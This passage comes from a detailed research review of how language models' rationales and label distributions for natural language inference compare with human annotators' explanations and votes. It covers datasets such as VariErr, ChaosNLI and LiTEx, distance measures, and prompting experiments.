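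Their result on outliers is a more direct concern for convex hulls. They prove that t-SNE can't place one point very far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside the main cluster. A highly unusual human reason might therefore appear among a model's ordinary rationales and count as covered. The outermost points also determine a hull's shape, so errors in their positions can change it considerably.

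Biologists have had a similar argument about maps of single-cell data. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) argue that reducing hundreds of dimensions to two inevitably causes serious distortion and makes the maps counterproductive for exploring data. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that this criticism relies on the wrong tests. They agree that the maps don't preserve distances, but find that the maps do preserve enough about neighbours and classes to be informative.

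Even if Lause and colleagues are right, their defence doesn't extend to convex hulls, which depend on distances and areas. Drawing the hull in the original space would not work either, because ten points in several hundred dimensions have such a thin hull that another explanation would almost never lie inside it. Nearly all the coverage *LiTEx* finds must therefore come from t-SNE flattening the embeddings.

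The reversed best-reference score avoids this problem. It is based on the nearest rationale to each human explanation. t-SNE preserves this kind of relationship best, but a researcher can compute the score directly from the embeddings, without a map. The score still rises with the number of rationales and doesn't measure whether they are valid.

### How varied models are beside people

A model can also differ from people in how much its rationales vary. Giulianelli and colleagues measure this kind of difference by comparing pairs of texts for the same input: two from people, two from the model, or one of each. The target is the amount of variation between people, not any one human text, and a model can miss it by varying too much or too little. The models they tested, which included GPT-2, varied more than people in stories and dialogue but less in translation and simplification.

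Zuo and colleagues made similar comparisons for the 500 VariErr items, using pairs of texts that defended the same label. They report similarity rather than distance, so lower scores mean more variation. The results before the models filtered their rationales include:

| Texts compared | Words | Three-word sequences | Three-tag sequences | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human explanations | 0.313 | 0.052 | 0.144 | 0.529 |
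| Two rationales, Llama 8B | 0.382 | 0.103 | 0.265 | 0.599 |
| Two rationales, Llama 70B | 0.310 | 0.030 | 0.201 | 0.595 |
| Two rationales, Qwen 7B | 0.211 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.533 |
| Two rationales, Qwen 72B | 0.266 | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.578 |
| Llama 8B and human | 0.233 | 0.020 | 0.116 | 0.450 |
| Llama 70B and human | 0.257 | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.515 |
| Qwen 7B and human | 0.207 | 0.015 | 0.101 | 0.469 |
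| Qwen 72B and human | 0.245 | 0.023 | 0.125 | 0.502 |

Each model repeated its own words less than people repeated one another's, except the smaller Llama model, which wrote about twice as many rationales as the others. But the models' sentences were more alike in structure than people's, and their embeddings were closer together, though only barely for the smaller Qwen model. It is plausible that the models often reworded similar ideas, even though the prompt had told them not to repeat or paraphrase an idea.

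Rationales were generally less similar to human explanations than those explanations were to each other. The difference was small for the larger Llama model, with a cosine of 0.515 against 0.529. Zuo and colleagues call the lower similarity consistent, but in their full results, all four models' rationales were more similar to human explanations (0.727 to 0.754) than two human explanations were to each other (0.713) when they counted single tags instead of sequences. Most English sentences contain nouns, verbs and articles, so this result is probably weak evidence about reasoning.

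These figures aren't directly comparable, for two reasons. The human explanations mostly come from different people who hadn't read each other's work, while each model generated all its reasons for a label in one list, where it could avoid repeating earlier entries. Giulianelli and colleagues raise the same concern about their dialogue data, where one person wrote several replies and could keep them varied. The averages also cover different mixtures of labels, because models gave reasons for nearly every label and people gave reasons for fewer than two per item. This difference alone could change the scores, since people's explanations for entailment are less varied in vocabulary than those for neutral.

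Filtering hardly affected the similarity scores. After the larger Llama model scored its own rationales along with all the others and discarded 30% of them, the cosine similarity of its rationales to human explanations rose only from 0.515 to 0.523. Either the model discarded many rationales that were no worse than the rest, or similarity to human explanations is a poor guide to whether a rationale is valid, and probably both are true to some extent.

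Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026), in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, use a design closer to the way people produce explanations. They gave models the exact instructions that human NLI annotators had received, with no worked examples, and treated each generated response as a separate participant. They tried three ways of creating a varied group of participants:

- changing the settings that control how a model generates text;
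- using models of different sizes from the same family;
- combining responses from distinct models.

Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to human ones, but their patterns of disagreement differed from people's, and they made some idiosyncratic judgments. Their explanations were longer than people's and varied substantially less in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models can help generate varied annotations but shouldn't simply replace human annotators, especially where researchers need an authentic record of disagreement.

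This is stronger evidence than EVADE's that models are less varied than people, because each response stands in for one annotator, whereas asking a single model for a list tests how many reasons it can produce. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* also cites earlier findings that people and models differ in sentence length and vocabulary, but explanations can share a style and still give different reasons, or make the same point in very different styles.

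### Reasons that nobody gave

None of these comparisons settles how to treat a valid reason that no annotator gave. Suppose model Y adds a fourth rationale, about the tank top, that readers would accept but that resembles none of the three explanations. If its highest score is 0.35, the model's average falls from 0.63 to 0.56. Area precision may also fall if the new point enlarges the hull. *LiTEx* examines whether models can find appropriate explanations that people missed, but its precision measure would penalize them for doing so.

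There is a case for marking down model rationales that match no human explanation. A researcher who wants models to stand in for annotators needs them to give the reasons people give, in roughly the same proportions, and a valid reason that would occur to almost nobody departs from that target. Models also produce arguments for nearly every label when asked, so giving full credit for new reasons would favour the model with the longest list. A reason's absence from the human explanations is also informative if enough people had the chance to give it. If one in five annotators would offer a reason, the chance that none of ten independent annotators does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

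With only three annotators, as in e-SNLI, the same reason would be missing 51% of the time. VariErr has even fewer explanations for an average label. People also tend to write down only one reason, so leaving out a second doesn't mean they would reject it. For example, the two annotators who chose only entailment for VariErr's Tommy item later accepted a colleague's explanation for neutral. If only a model had suggested that explanation, best-reference scoring would probably have treated it as a failure, even though people find it sensible.

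The objection is decisive when the aim is to judge how good the rationales are. If a rationale matches no human explanation, that is a reason to check it, but not to mark it down. Annotators could judge the unmatched rationales as they judged one another's explanations in VariErr, without knowing that a model wrote them. Researchers could then report the accepted ones separately from those that match a human explanation. When the aim is to imitate a group of people, reasons that no annotator gave should count against a model, but only if each item has enough annotators to tell a rare reason from one that three people happened to leave out.

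## Testing explanations by the label distributions they predict

Asking annotators to judge every unmatched rationale takes time, so some researchers use an indirect test. They prompt a model with a few reasons for an item's labels, ask it to label the item, and record the probability it gives each label. If the probabilities move closer to the votes of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators, the reasons seem to have given the model information about how people read the item.

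This test needs no raters or reference explanations, and it doesn't penalise a rationale for making a point that no annotator made. However, if a model's rationales help as much as human explanations do, that doesn't show that they are as good. In experiments from 2024, model rationales helped as much as human explanations, including rationales that a human checker had rejected.

### Three measures of distance

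In the formulas below, p is the share of people who chose a label, q is the model's probability for that label, and each sum runs over the three labels.

- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: KL(p, q) = Σ p × ln(p / q)
- Jensen-Shannon distance: √(½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)), where m = (p + q) / 2
- Total variation distance: ½ × Σ |p − q|

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Researchers put the human one first, which makes the divergence large when the model gives little probability to a label that many people chose. Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with their average, so their order doesn't matter. It stays below 0.84 with natural logarithms and is at most 1 with base-2 logarithms. Total variation distance is the share of votes that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.

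In a LiveNLI example from Jiang and colleagues, the premise describes Asians as a significant part of the poor population who historically could not use services for the poor, and the hypothesis is that Asians are usually not poor. The human distribution was 0% entailment, 15% neutral and 85% contradiction. GPT-3 predicted 70% entailment, 10% neutral and 20% contradiction. Its rationale was that being a significant part of the poor population implies not usually being poor.

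- KL divergence: 0.15 × ln(0.15 / 0.1) + 0.85 × ln(0.85 / 0.2) = 0.06 + 1.23 = 1.29
- Jensen-Shannon distance: the average distribution is [0.35, 0.125, 0.525], and the two KL divergences from it are 0.437 and 0.270, so the distance is √(0.707 / 2) = 0.59
- Total variation distance: (0.70 + 0.05 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.70

All three measures rate this as a poor prediction, but they disagree about others. The table adds two invented predictions for the same item:

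| Prediction [entailment, neutral, contradiction] | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: [0.7, 0.1, 0.2] | 1.29 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| All contradiction: [0, 0, 1] | 1.30 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Equal thirds | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The second prediction has the right top label and misplaces only 15% of the votes, yet its KL divergence is as bad as GPT-3's. The formula divides by the model's probability for neutral, which is zero, so the true value is infinite. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by adding 0.00001 to every probability. Adding 0.001 instead would reduce the divergence from 1.30 to 0.62, so the score can depend heavily on an arbitrary constant.

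The cautious prediction, equal thirds, also has the best KL divergence here. Across the LiveNLI test items, equal thirds had an average KL divergence of 0.35, while GPT-3's averages ranged from 0.68 to 1.30 depending on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues conclude that differences in KL divergence may mean little when every model does worse than equal thirds.

### GPT-3's label predictions on LiveNLI

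That experiment was an early test of whether LiveNLI's explanations help a model predict label distributions. Each prompt had 16 worked examples with their label distributions, and some prompts also included the longest human explanation for each label. GPT-3 then predicted the distribution for a new item. The researchers repeated this with three random divisions of 102 items into examples and test items:

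| Prompt | Worked examples | Mean Jensen-Shannon distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain, then predict | 16 | 0.272 | 0.015 |
| Predict, then explain | 16 | 0.278 | 0.034 |
| Predict only | 16 | 0.284 | 0.016 |
| Predict only | 32 | 0.268 | 0.025 |
| Equal thirds, without a model | – | 0.285 | – |

The published averages for total variation distance are around 0.6, which can't be right. A total variation distance of 0.6 requires a Jensen-Shannon distance of at least 0.42. The averages are roughly twice the expected size, perhaps because the calculation left out the factor of ½. Jensen-Shannon distance is therefore the safer comparison.

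Having GPT-3 explain before predicting improved on predicting alone by 0.012, less than the variation between test sets. The two conditions also differed in two ways, because explaining first added human explanations to the prompt and had GPT-3 write its own rationales before predicting. In the predict-then-explain condition, GPT-3 gave its probabilities before writing any rationale for the item, so any benefit, here only 0.006, must have come from the worked examples.

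The prompt could fit at most 16 examples with their explanations. Leaving the explanations out made room for 32, which worked slightly better than explaining first. For GPT-3, people's votes on 16 more items helped at least as much as their explanations for the first 16.

GPT-3 spread its probabilities much more evenly when it explained first, which probably accounts for part of the benefit. When it only predicted, it wrongly gave at least one label a probability of zero on 40% of the items. Arguing for a label may have led it to give that label some probability.

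In a second experiment on 259 test items, Jiang and colleagues scored the sets of labels that GPT-3 gave in response to the three prompts from the study of its rationales. They counted a label as correct if more than 20% of annotators had chosen it, and an answer as correct only if it contained all the correct labels and no others.

| Prompt | Exactly right | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|
| Predict only | 25.3% | 1.92 |
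| Predict, then explain | 24.7% | 1.78 |
| Explain, then predict | 19.9% | 1.90 |
| Always all three labels | 14.3% | 3.00 |

This time, explaining first did significantly worse than either of the other prompts. GPT-3 named about as many labels as when it only predicted, so the worse result didn't come from naming too many. Bad rationales may have led it to wrong labels, although the researchers didn't test this. The other two prompts did about equally well, so the human explanations in the worked examples had no detectable effect on accuracy.

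### Explanations of the item itself

The human explanations in GPT-3's prompts were about other items, so GPT-3 might have learned from them what a good reason looks like, but not how people read the item it was labelling. In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave each model explanations of the item it had to label. They used the 341 VariErr items with exactly four explanations and compared the models' predictions with ChaosNLI's votes.

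The prompt presented the explanations as comments on the item, followed by a multiple-choice question with entailment, neutral and contradiction as options A, B and C. Models tend to be biased toward particular letters, so the researchers tried all six ways of assigning the labels to the letters and averaged the results. They tested Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B.

Before a model writes its first word, it computes a numerical score for every word it could write. The researchers converted the scores for A, B and C into a distribution in two ways. They either divided each score by the total or used softmax, the usual conversion, with a "temperature" of 20, which shrinks the differences between the scores. Both methods would turn hypothetical scores of 25, 20 and 15 into about 42%, 33% and 25%, while ordinary softmax would give 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing.

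The resulting distributions are much flatter than the models' real probabilities. Llama 3's were so close to equal thirds that the researchers had to enlarge their plot more than threefold to see its shape. The results also depend more than they should on the choice of method. Switching from simple division to softmax, with no explanations in the prompt, lowered Llama 3's KL divergence from 0.259 to 0.231. Keeping simple division and adding four people's explanations and their labels lowered it only to 0.235 at best.

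Comparisons that use the same formula are still informative. For the table, the models received one explanation at a time, and the researchers averaged the four results. In some prompts, each explanation ended with a phrase such as "so I choose neutral", while other prompts did not show the annotator's label.

| Prompt | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no explanations | 0.259 | 0.262 | 0.689 |
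| Llama 3, explanations with labels hidden | 0.257 | 0.261 | 0.818 |
| Llama 3, explanations with labels shown | 0.243 | 0.253 | 0.809 |
| Mixtral, no explanations | 0.433 | 0.291 | 0.609 |
| Mixtral, explanations with labels hidden | 0.339 | 0.258 | 0.731 |
| Mixtral, explanations with labels shown | 0.245 | 0.211 | 0.719 |

Distance correlation measures whether, across the whole set of items, those with very different human label distributions also have very different model distributions. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a model that always gives each label a probability of one third scores 0. Flattening all the distributions by the same factor doesn't change the score, which makes it a useful check here.

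The explanations barely improved Llama 3's KL divergence until the researchers also revealed the labels. They accounted for all of the improvement in distance correlation, however, and revealing the labels made that score slightly worse.

The reasons themselves may have helped, but a model can still infer hidden labels from the explanations. One VariErr explanation for the item about newspaper preprints is that the premise doesn't give the maximum cost, and most readers would guess that its author chose neutral. A model that can guess the label from each explanation has four people's answers to the question that ChaosNLI asked a hundred people.

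The four VariErr votes alone have a distance correlation of 0.688 with ChaosNLI's votes, almost the same as Llama 3's 0.689 without explanations. Combining two imperfect predictions often gives a better one, so an increase to about 0.81 with explanations could come from the votes and the model's own judgment together, even if the reasons in the explanations add nothing.

Neither *Seeing the Big through the Small* nor the follow-up study includes the obvious control, a prompt that gives the four labels without the reasons. Without it, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the reasons and how much from the labels themselves.

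The researchers also found that two sets of distributions can be similarly close to the human votes but differ in how useful they are for training. They trained RoBERTa on each set and tested it on other ChaosNLI items, as Zuo and colleagues later did with EVADE's labels. With labels shown, Mixtral's and Llama 3's distributions had almost the same KL divergence from the human votes (0.245 and 0.243), but RoBERTa's F1 was 0.565 after training on Mixtral's and 0.620 after training on Llama 3's. Distance correlation had favoured Llama 3 by a wide margin.

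### Replacing explanations with rationales

In the follow-up, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, replaced the human explanations of the same 341 items with rationales written by the model being tested. The model first listed all the reasons it could find for each label. The researchers then chose some of them in one of two ways:

- With human labels as a guide, they matched the rationales to VariErr's votes. If two annotators had chosen entailment, one neutral and one contradiction, they used two rationales for entailment and one for each other label.
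- Without human labels, they used one rationale for each label on every item.

They usually picked the longest rationales available. Picking the first ones in the model's list made little difference.

| Reasons in the prompt | GPT-4o, KL | GPT-4o, Jensen-Shannon | Llama 3, KL | Llama 3, Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.262 |
| Human explanations | 0.187 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.250 |
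| Rationales chosen by human labels | 0.192 | 0.209 | 0.234 | 0.247 |
| One rationale for each label | 0.252 | 0.242 | 0.295 | 0.278 |

When the researchers used human labels to choose the model's rationales, the rationales worked about as well as human explanations. GPT-4o did slightly worse with them and Llama 3 slightly better. This result is useful for estimating label distributions with little human effort, because four people can each choose a label in seconds and a model can supply the reasons.

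The human labels mattered more than who wrote the rationales. For GPT-4o, rationales chosen by human labels reduced KL divergence by 0.073, but one rationale for each label reduced it by only 0.013. With Llama 3, one rationale for each label was worse than no rationales by both measures, probably because equal numbers of rationales pushed its predictions towards a probability of one third for each label. Distance correlation was higher with these rationales (0.744) than for Llama 3 alone (0.689), so they may have contained some useful information about the items.

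In another test, the researchers chose Llama 3's rationales using the five original MNLI votes instead of VariErr's four, which raised the distance correlation from 0.760 to 0.849. The MNLI votes themselves also correlate more closely with ChaosNLI's (0.795, against 0.688 for VariErr's). Llama 3 wrote the rationales in both cases, so the improvement probably came from better information about how people vote.

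Llama 3's answers changed very little when its own rationales replaced human explanations. The KL divergence between its label distributions under these two conditions was 0.004, compared with 0.029 between its distributions with human explanations and with no reasons. Yet the rationales were not close copies of the explanations they replaced, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.50. Either the two sets of texts made equivalent points in different words, or the points had little effect on Llama 3's answers.

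### The right labels with irrelevant reasons

*A Rose by Any Other Name* tested whether the content of the explanations matters by keeping the human labels but replacing each explanation with a rationale for the same label from a different item. For example, an annotator's reason for choosing neutral on a sentence about newspapers might be replaced with a reason for choosing neutral on a sentence about a church. The table shows the results for Llama 3, along with RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set of distributions. The first row uses the four VariErr votes directly, without Llama 3.

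| Source of the distributions | KL | Distance correlation | RoBERTa F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four human votes | 3.604 | 0.688 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3 alone | 0.259 | 0.689 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3 with human explanations | 0.238 | 0.771 | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 with its own rationales, chosen by human labels | 0.234 | 0.760 | 0.626 |
| Llama 3 with irrelevant rationales for the same labels | 0.274 | 0.709 | 0.599 |

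KL divergence was worse with irrelevant explanations than with none, and it worsened steadily as the researchers replaced one, two, three and then all four of the explanations with irrelevant ones. They conclude that relevant content is crucial, and on this measure they are right that adding arbitrary text to the labels is not enough.

But this experiment can't replace a test of a prompt with labels alone. The instructions told Llama 3 to base its answer "carefully and fairly" on the comments. Four comments about other subjects could easily worsen the predictions of a model that would have done well with only the labels. The results show that off-topic reasons do harm, but they don't show that good reasons help.

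The F1 scores suggest that much of the benefit came from the labels. Training RoBERTa on Llama 3's distributions with irrelevant reasons gave an F1 of 0.599, much closer to the 0.616 with human explanations than to the 0.522 with no reasons. Using the four votes without any language model gave about the same score, 0.594. The human explanations therefore added only 0.022 to the score from the votes alone, a small difference on a test set of about 630 items.

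The results for BERT give more support to the researchers' view. Its F1 was 0.487 after training on Llama 3's distributions without reasons, 0.511 with irrelevant reasons and 0.556 with human explanations. Relevant reasons therefore seem to help, but how much depends on the measure and the model being trained.

### Rationales that a checker rejected

*A Rose by Any Other Name* also tests more directly whether good reasons help more than bad ones. One person checked 1,581 of Llama 3's rationales, about 16 for each of 100 items. The checker judged whether each rationale described the premise and hypothesis correctly, and whether it added relevant information that supported a reasonable label. Jiang and colleagues asked similar questions about GPT-3's rationales.

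The researchers then replaced human explanations with rationales the checker had approved, or with ones it had rejected. They either replaced as many explanations as possible or used at most one rationale for each label people had chosen. The remaining human explanations stayed in the prompt.

| Reasons in the prompt | Explanations replaced | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Distance correlation | RoBERTa F1 |
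|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.684 | 0.512 |
| Human explanations only | 0% | 0.240 | 0.249 | 0.750 | 0.597 |
| Approved rationales, as many as possible | 75.75% | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.733 | 0.594 |
| Approved rationales, one per label | 55.25% | 0.240 | 0.248 | 0.739 | 0.597 |
| Rejected rationales, as many as possible | 68.5% | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.752 | 0.599 |
| Rejected rationales, one per label | 63.25% | 0.237 | 0.246 | 0.761 | 0.607 |

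The rejected rationales did at least as well as the approved ones on all four measures, though the differences are too small to show that they are better. If the test measured the quality of rationales, replacing more than 60% of the human explanations with rejected rationales should have made the results worse.

GPT-3's rationale for contradiction in the Saint-Etienne item, which actually argued for neutral, shows how this could happen. Suppose a researcher put it into one of these prompts, followed by "so I choose contradiction". Half of ChaosNLI's annotators chose contradiction for that item, so a model that ignored the argument and used only the stated label would move its predicted distribution closer to theirs. The rationale would then be useful in the test even though it is a bad reason for choosing contradiction.

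The test can be defended in several ways. Only one person checked the rationales, and that person may have been too strict, since an accurate rationale could fail the second question by adding no information. Some of the rejected rationales were probably harmless restatements of the two sentences. The human explanations left in the prompt may also have made up for bad rationales. But those explanations can't easily explain why the approved rationales had no advantage, because in the comparison with one rationale per label, the prompts with approved rationales kept more of the human explanations and still did slightly worse.

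The researchers suggest that the rejected rationales worked well because they were more varied. On a combined measure of similarity in words, sentence structure and meaning, the rejected rationales for an item averaged 0.455 to 0.457, compared with 0.466 to 0.474 for the approved ones and 0.428 for human explanations. These differences are small, and the researchers acknowledge that more variety doesn't always go with better results in their other experiments. Even if they are right, a test doesn't measure validity if it rewards variety whether or not the reasons are good.

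A result from newer reasoning models also suggests that a model's own tendencies matter more than the text it reads. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave models one another's written reasoning about MNLI items from ChaosNLI. Which model read the reasoning accounted for 83.3% of the variation in distance from the human votes, while the text accounted for 8.7%.

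Irrelevant reasons did harm and rejected ones did not, so the test can probably detect a reason about the wrong item, but not one based on a misreading of the right item or one that supports a different label. To measure quality, researchers would need to keep the labels fixed and compare sound reasons, unsound reasons on the same subject, and no reasons.

VariErr already includes validity judgments that could be used for such a comparison. *Seeing the Big through the Small* mentions using them to separate better explanations from worse ones, but leaves the experiment to future work.

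## Prompting with kinds of reasoning

The experiments on label distributions put whole explanations or rationales into the prompt. Human explanations are expensive because someone has to write new ones for every item. To reduce this cost, *LiTEx* sorted human explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, described the kinds to a model, and asked it for rationales of each kind that suited an item. If this works, people only need to explain enough items to establish the kinds, and a model can write rationales for items that nobody has explained.

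### The eight kinds

Six of the kinds of reasoning use only the two sentences, and the last two use world knowledge. Most of the examples below paraphrase e-SNLI explanations.

| Kind | What the explanation relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Two phrases refer to the same person or thing | The "person biking" is the man in the premise |
| Syntactic | The hypothesis restructures the premise but keeps its meaning | "The women were walking downtown" rephrases the premise |
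| Semantic | The meanings of words are related | A red plaid hat is a type of hat |
| Pragmatic | A sentence implies or presupposes something | A girl who takes off her shoes is then barefoot |
| Absence of Mention | The premise leaves out something in the hypothesis | The premise doesn't mention a lake |
| Logic Conflict | Two claims exclude each other | There can't be both two men and three |
| Factual Knowledge | An everyday fact | Fire is hot |
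| Inferential Knowledge | A custom, a norm or a likely cause | People don't usually wear tank tops in Alaska |

For the man in the Alaska sweatshirt, the explanation about the garments is Logic Conflict and the one about the cold is Inferential Knowledge. These two explanations give different reasons, but two wordings of the same reason can also be classified as different kinds. *LiTEx* classifies "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" as Logic Conflict, but "Tall and short are not the same" as Semantic.

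The researchers took 1,002 e-SNLI items, each with three explanations. They split explanations that contained several inferences, which raised the total from 3,006 to 3,108. One trained annotator then assigned each explanation to a single kind of reasoning. To check the taxonomy, the same annotator and a second one independently sorted 201 explanations of 67 other items. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.862.

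Some kinds of reasoning were still hard to tell apart. For example, two annotators disagreed about an explanation that "laying on" a rug is a rephrasing of being "on" it. One called it Syntactic because the wording had changed, and the other called it Semantic because "laying" describes a posture.

Such boundaries affect the finding that 61% of the items had explanations of more than one kind. The figure was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral. Jiang and colleagues found the reverse for vocabulary, which varied least for entailment and most for neutral. The design of the taxonomy probably accounts for much of the difference. Syntactic, Semantic and Pragmatic explanations mostly support entailment, so explanations of that label can be split among three closely related kinds. Explanations of neutral often just point out that the premise doesn't mention something, which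 is always classed as Absence of Mention.

Models can learn the taxonomy to some extent. BERT, trained on half of the explanations, classified 70% of the rest correctly. Always guessing the most common kind, Inferential Knowledge, would get 31% right. GPT-4o classified 58% correctly when given definitions and two examples of each kind. It often confused Syntactic with Semantic and Factual with Inferential Knowledge, pairs that people also find hard to distinguish.

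### Four ways to ask for rationales

The main experiment tested whether descriptions of the kinds help a model write rationales that resemble human explanations. The researchers gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama 3.3 70B each item with its e-SNLI label, so the models never had to choose a label themselves. They compared four prompts:

- Label only: the model lists all possible reasons for the label.
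- Highlights: the model first picks three sets of relevant words in the two sentences, then writes reasons that focus on them.
- Taxonomy in two stages: the model first chooses the kinds that could support the label. For each chosen kind, a new prompt then asks for as many reasons as possible.
- Taxonomy in one stage: a single prompt describes all eight kinds, and the model chooses the suitable ones and writes all the reasons it can for each.

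The second-stage prompts also included an e-SNLI item with a human explanation of the requested kind. The published one-stage prompt has only the descriptions.

The table gives best-reference scores, with cosine similarity first and ROUGE-L second.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-v3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.556 / 0.272 | 0.428 / 0.245 | 0.466 / 0.250 |
| Highlights | 0.554 / 0.269 | 0.464 / 0.242 | 0.367 / 0.199 |
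| Taxonomy, two stages | 0.593 / 0.314 | 0.544 / 0.293 | 0.609 / 0.321 |
| Taxonomy, one stage | 0.608 / 0.323 | 0.556 / 0.306 | 0.505 / 0.262 |

Both taxonomy prompts beat the label-only prompt on both measures for all three models. The improvement was modest for GPT-4o and larger for DeepSeek-v3.

Llama gained 0.143 in cosine similarity with the two-stage prompts but only 0.039 with the one-stage prompt. The human examples in the two-stage prompts may explain part of this difference, since they show the model what e-SNLI explanations sound like. They can't explain all of it, because the other two models did slightly better with the one-stage prompt.

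Brevity could also have helped, since e-SNLI explanations are short. GPT-4o's rationales averaged 20 words with two stages and 25 with the label alone. But they averaged almost 27 words with one stage, which gave the higher scores, so brevity is probably a minor factor.

### Did highlights help?

*LiTEx* concludes that highlights don't help a model write relevant rationales. This is a fair summary of the table above, where highlights made almost no difference for GPT-4o, lowered both of Llama's scores, and raised only DeepSeek-v3's cosine similarity.

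The researchers also tried the e-SNLI annotators' own highlights, and they presented highlights either as a list of word positions or as asterisks around the words. With human highlights in asterisks, DeepSeek-v3's cosine similarity was 0.551, almost as high as the 0.556 from the one-stage taxonomy prompt, but it was only 0.463 when the same highlights were given as word positions. Llama scored 0.499 with human highlights in asterisks, somewhat better than with the label alone, while GPT-4o scored 0.519, worse than with the label alone.

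*LiTEx* describes the differences between the two highlight formats as generally minor, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek-v3's results. The main comparison gave highlights as word positions, and a model may have trouble counting words to find the ones at positions 12 to 16. Even with asterisks, DeepSeek-v3's ROUGE-L was 0.261, well below the taxonomy's 0.306. Highlights therefore seem less useful than the taxonomy overall, but the main comparison probably understates their usefulness.

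### Coverage and the number of rationales

Coverage increased far more than similarity did. The table compares the label-only prompt with the one-stage taxonomy prompt on the four hull measures.

| Model | Full coverage | Partial coverage | Area recall | Area precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% → 10.7% | 21.6% → 56.1% | 16.5% → 49.3% | 5.7% → 5.6% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 4.0% → 17.8% | 20.5% → 61.8% | 17.5% → 54.7% | 2.7% → 3.8% |
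| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.7% → 16.7% | 15.4% → 65.2% | 12.2% → 59.8% | 2.9% → 5.7% |

With the taxonomy prompts, the model's hull contained at least one human explanation for more than half of the items. Part of this gain may come from longer lists of rationales, since these prompts call for every suitable kind of reason.

*LiTEx* acknowledges that list length matters and reports averages for the three models that range from 3.59 to 6.14 rationales per item. The two-stage prompts must have produced longer lists for GPT-4o, because an annotator later checked 8,373 of its two-stage rationales, or about 8.4 for each of the 1,002 items. If the published averages include every prompt, GPT-4o's other prompts must have produced fewer rationales per item.

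However, the coverage figures come from the one-stage prompt, whose list lengths are unknown. A researcher could count the generated rationales, which are public and stored in separate files for each prompt.

Area precision gives a rough check in the meantime. If a model scattered extra rationales at random over the map, its hull would grow and recall would rise, but precision, the share of its hull that overlaps with the human one, would stay about the same. GPT-4o's results fit this pattern. Precision rose for the other two models, so their larger hulls were also better placed. Llama's precision nearly doubled, but only to the level GPT-4o reached with label-only prompting.

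The similarity scores are better evidence for the taxonomy. They average over a model's rationales, so a longer list doesn't automatically raise them, and a list padded with unusual reasons would normally lower them. The consistent gains suggest that a general description of how people reason brings rationales closer to what people write, even when the prompt doesn't explain the item itself.

It is less clear that these particular kinds of reasoning are responsible. The four prompts don't include one that asks for eight different short reasons, or one that uses eight kinds chosen without looking at human explanations, and either might do as well.

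### What one annotator checked

The only human check of the rationales in *LiTEx* covers a small part of what makes a rationale good. For each of the 8,373 rationales from GPT-4o's two-stage prompts, one annotator judged whether it supported the label and whether it matched the kind of reasoning the prompt requested. By these judgments, 98.3% supported the label and 83.8% matched the requested kind.

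| Kind requested | Share of rationales | Supports the label | Matches the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 3.3% | 97.5% | 57.2% |
| Syntactic | 9.3% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Semantic | 21.5% | 95.1% | 70.6% |
| Pragmatic | 1.6% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Absence of Mention | 45.7% | 99.2% | 92.5% |
| Logic Conflict | 5.2% | 98.8% | 63.0% |
| Factual Knowledge | 11.4% | 99.2% | 82.4% |
| Inferential Knowledge | 2.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% |

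The first result is much better than the 81% that Jiang and colleagues reported for GPT-3. GPT-4o is a stronger model, but it also had an easier task. It explained one fixed label per item, while GPT-3 explained several labels for items on which people disagree.

The annotator also didn't judge whether the rationales reflected a sensible reading of the sentences or contained anything useful to readers. No one compared them with rationales from the label-only or highlight prompts. If those also support their labels 98% of the time, the taxonomy made no difference to that rate.

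The item about the person and the pile of coconuts shows why a comparison would be worthwhile. When GPT-4o was prompted with the taxonomy, one of its rationales for entailment was that the hypothesis "simplifies the structure of the premise" by focusing on how close the person is to the coconuts. *LiTEx* counts this as an additional kind of reasoning, but it reads more like a linguist's note than a reason to believe the hypothesis. When GPT-4o was prompted with the label alone, one of its rationales was that nothing indicates any significant distance between the person and the coconuts. That argument is also weak, because a lack of evidence for distance doesn't establish that they are close, so a reader might prefer either rationale.

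Absence of Mention accounts for 46% of the rationales in the table, although only a third of the items are neutral, the label that this kind usually supports. If all of these rationales were for neutral items, GPT-4o wrote nearly 12 for each. The instruction to write as many rationales as possible may explain this, since a photo caption leaves out countless details.

Inferential Knowledge accounts for 2% of the rationales, compared with 31% of the human explanations. The 2% is based on the kind of reasoning each prompt requested. Some rationales used a different kind, but too few to close most of the gap. GPT-4o came closer to individual human explanations even though its mix of reasoning was very different from people's.

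This mixture may also have raised the similarity scores. Explanations of neutral items often have the form "the premise doesn't say X", and a dozen rationales in that form could all closely match the same explanation.

### The same kind of reason under different labels

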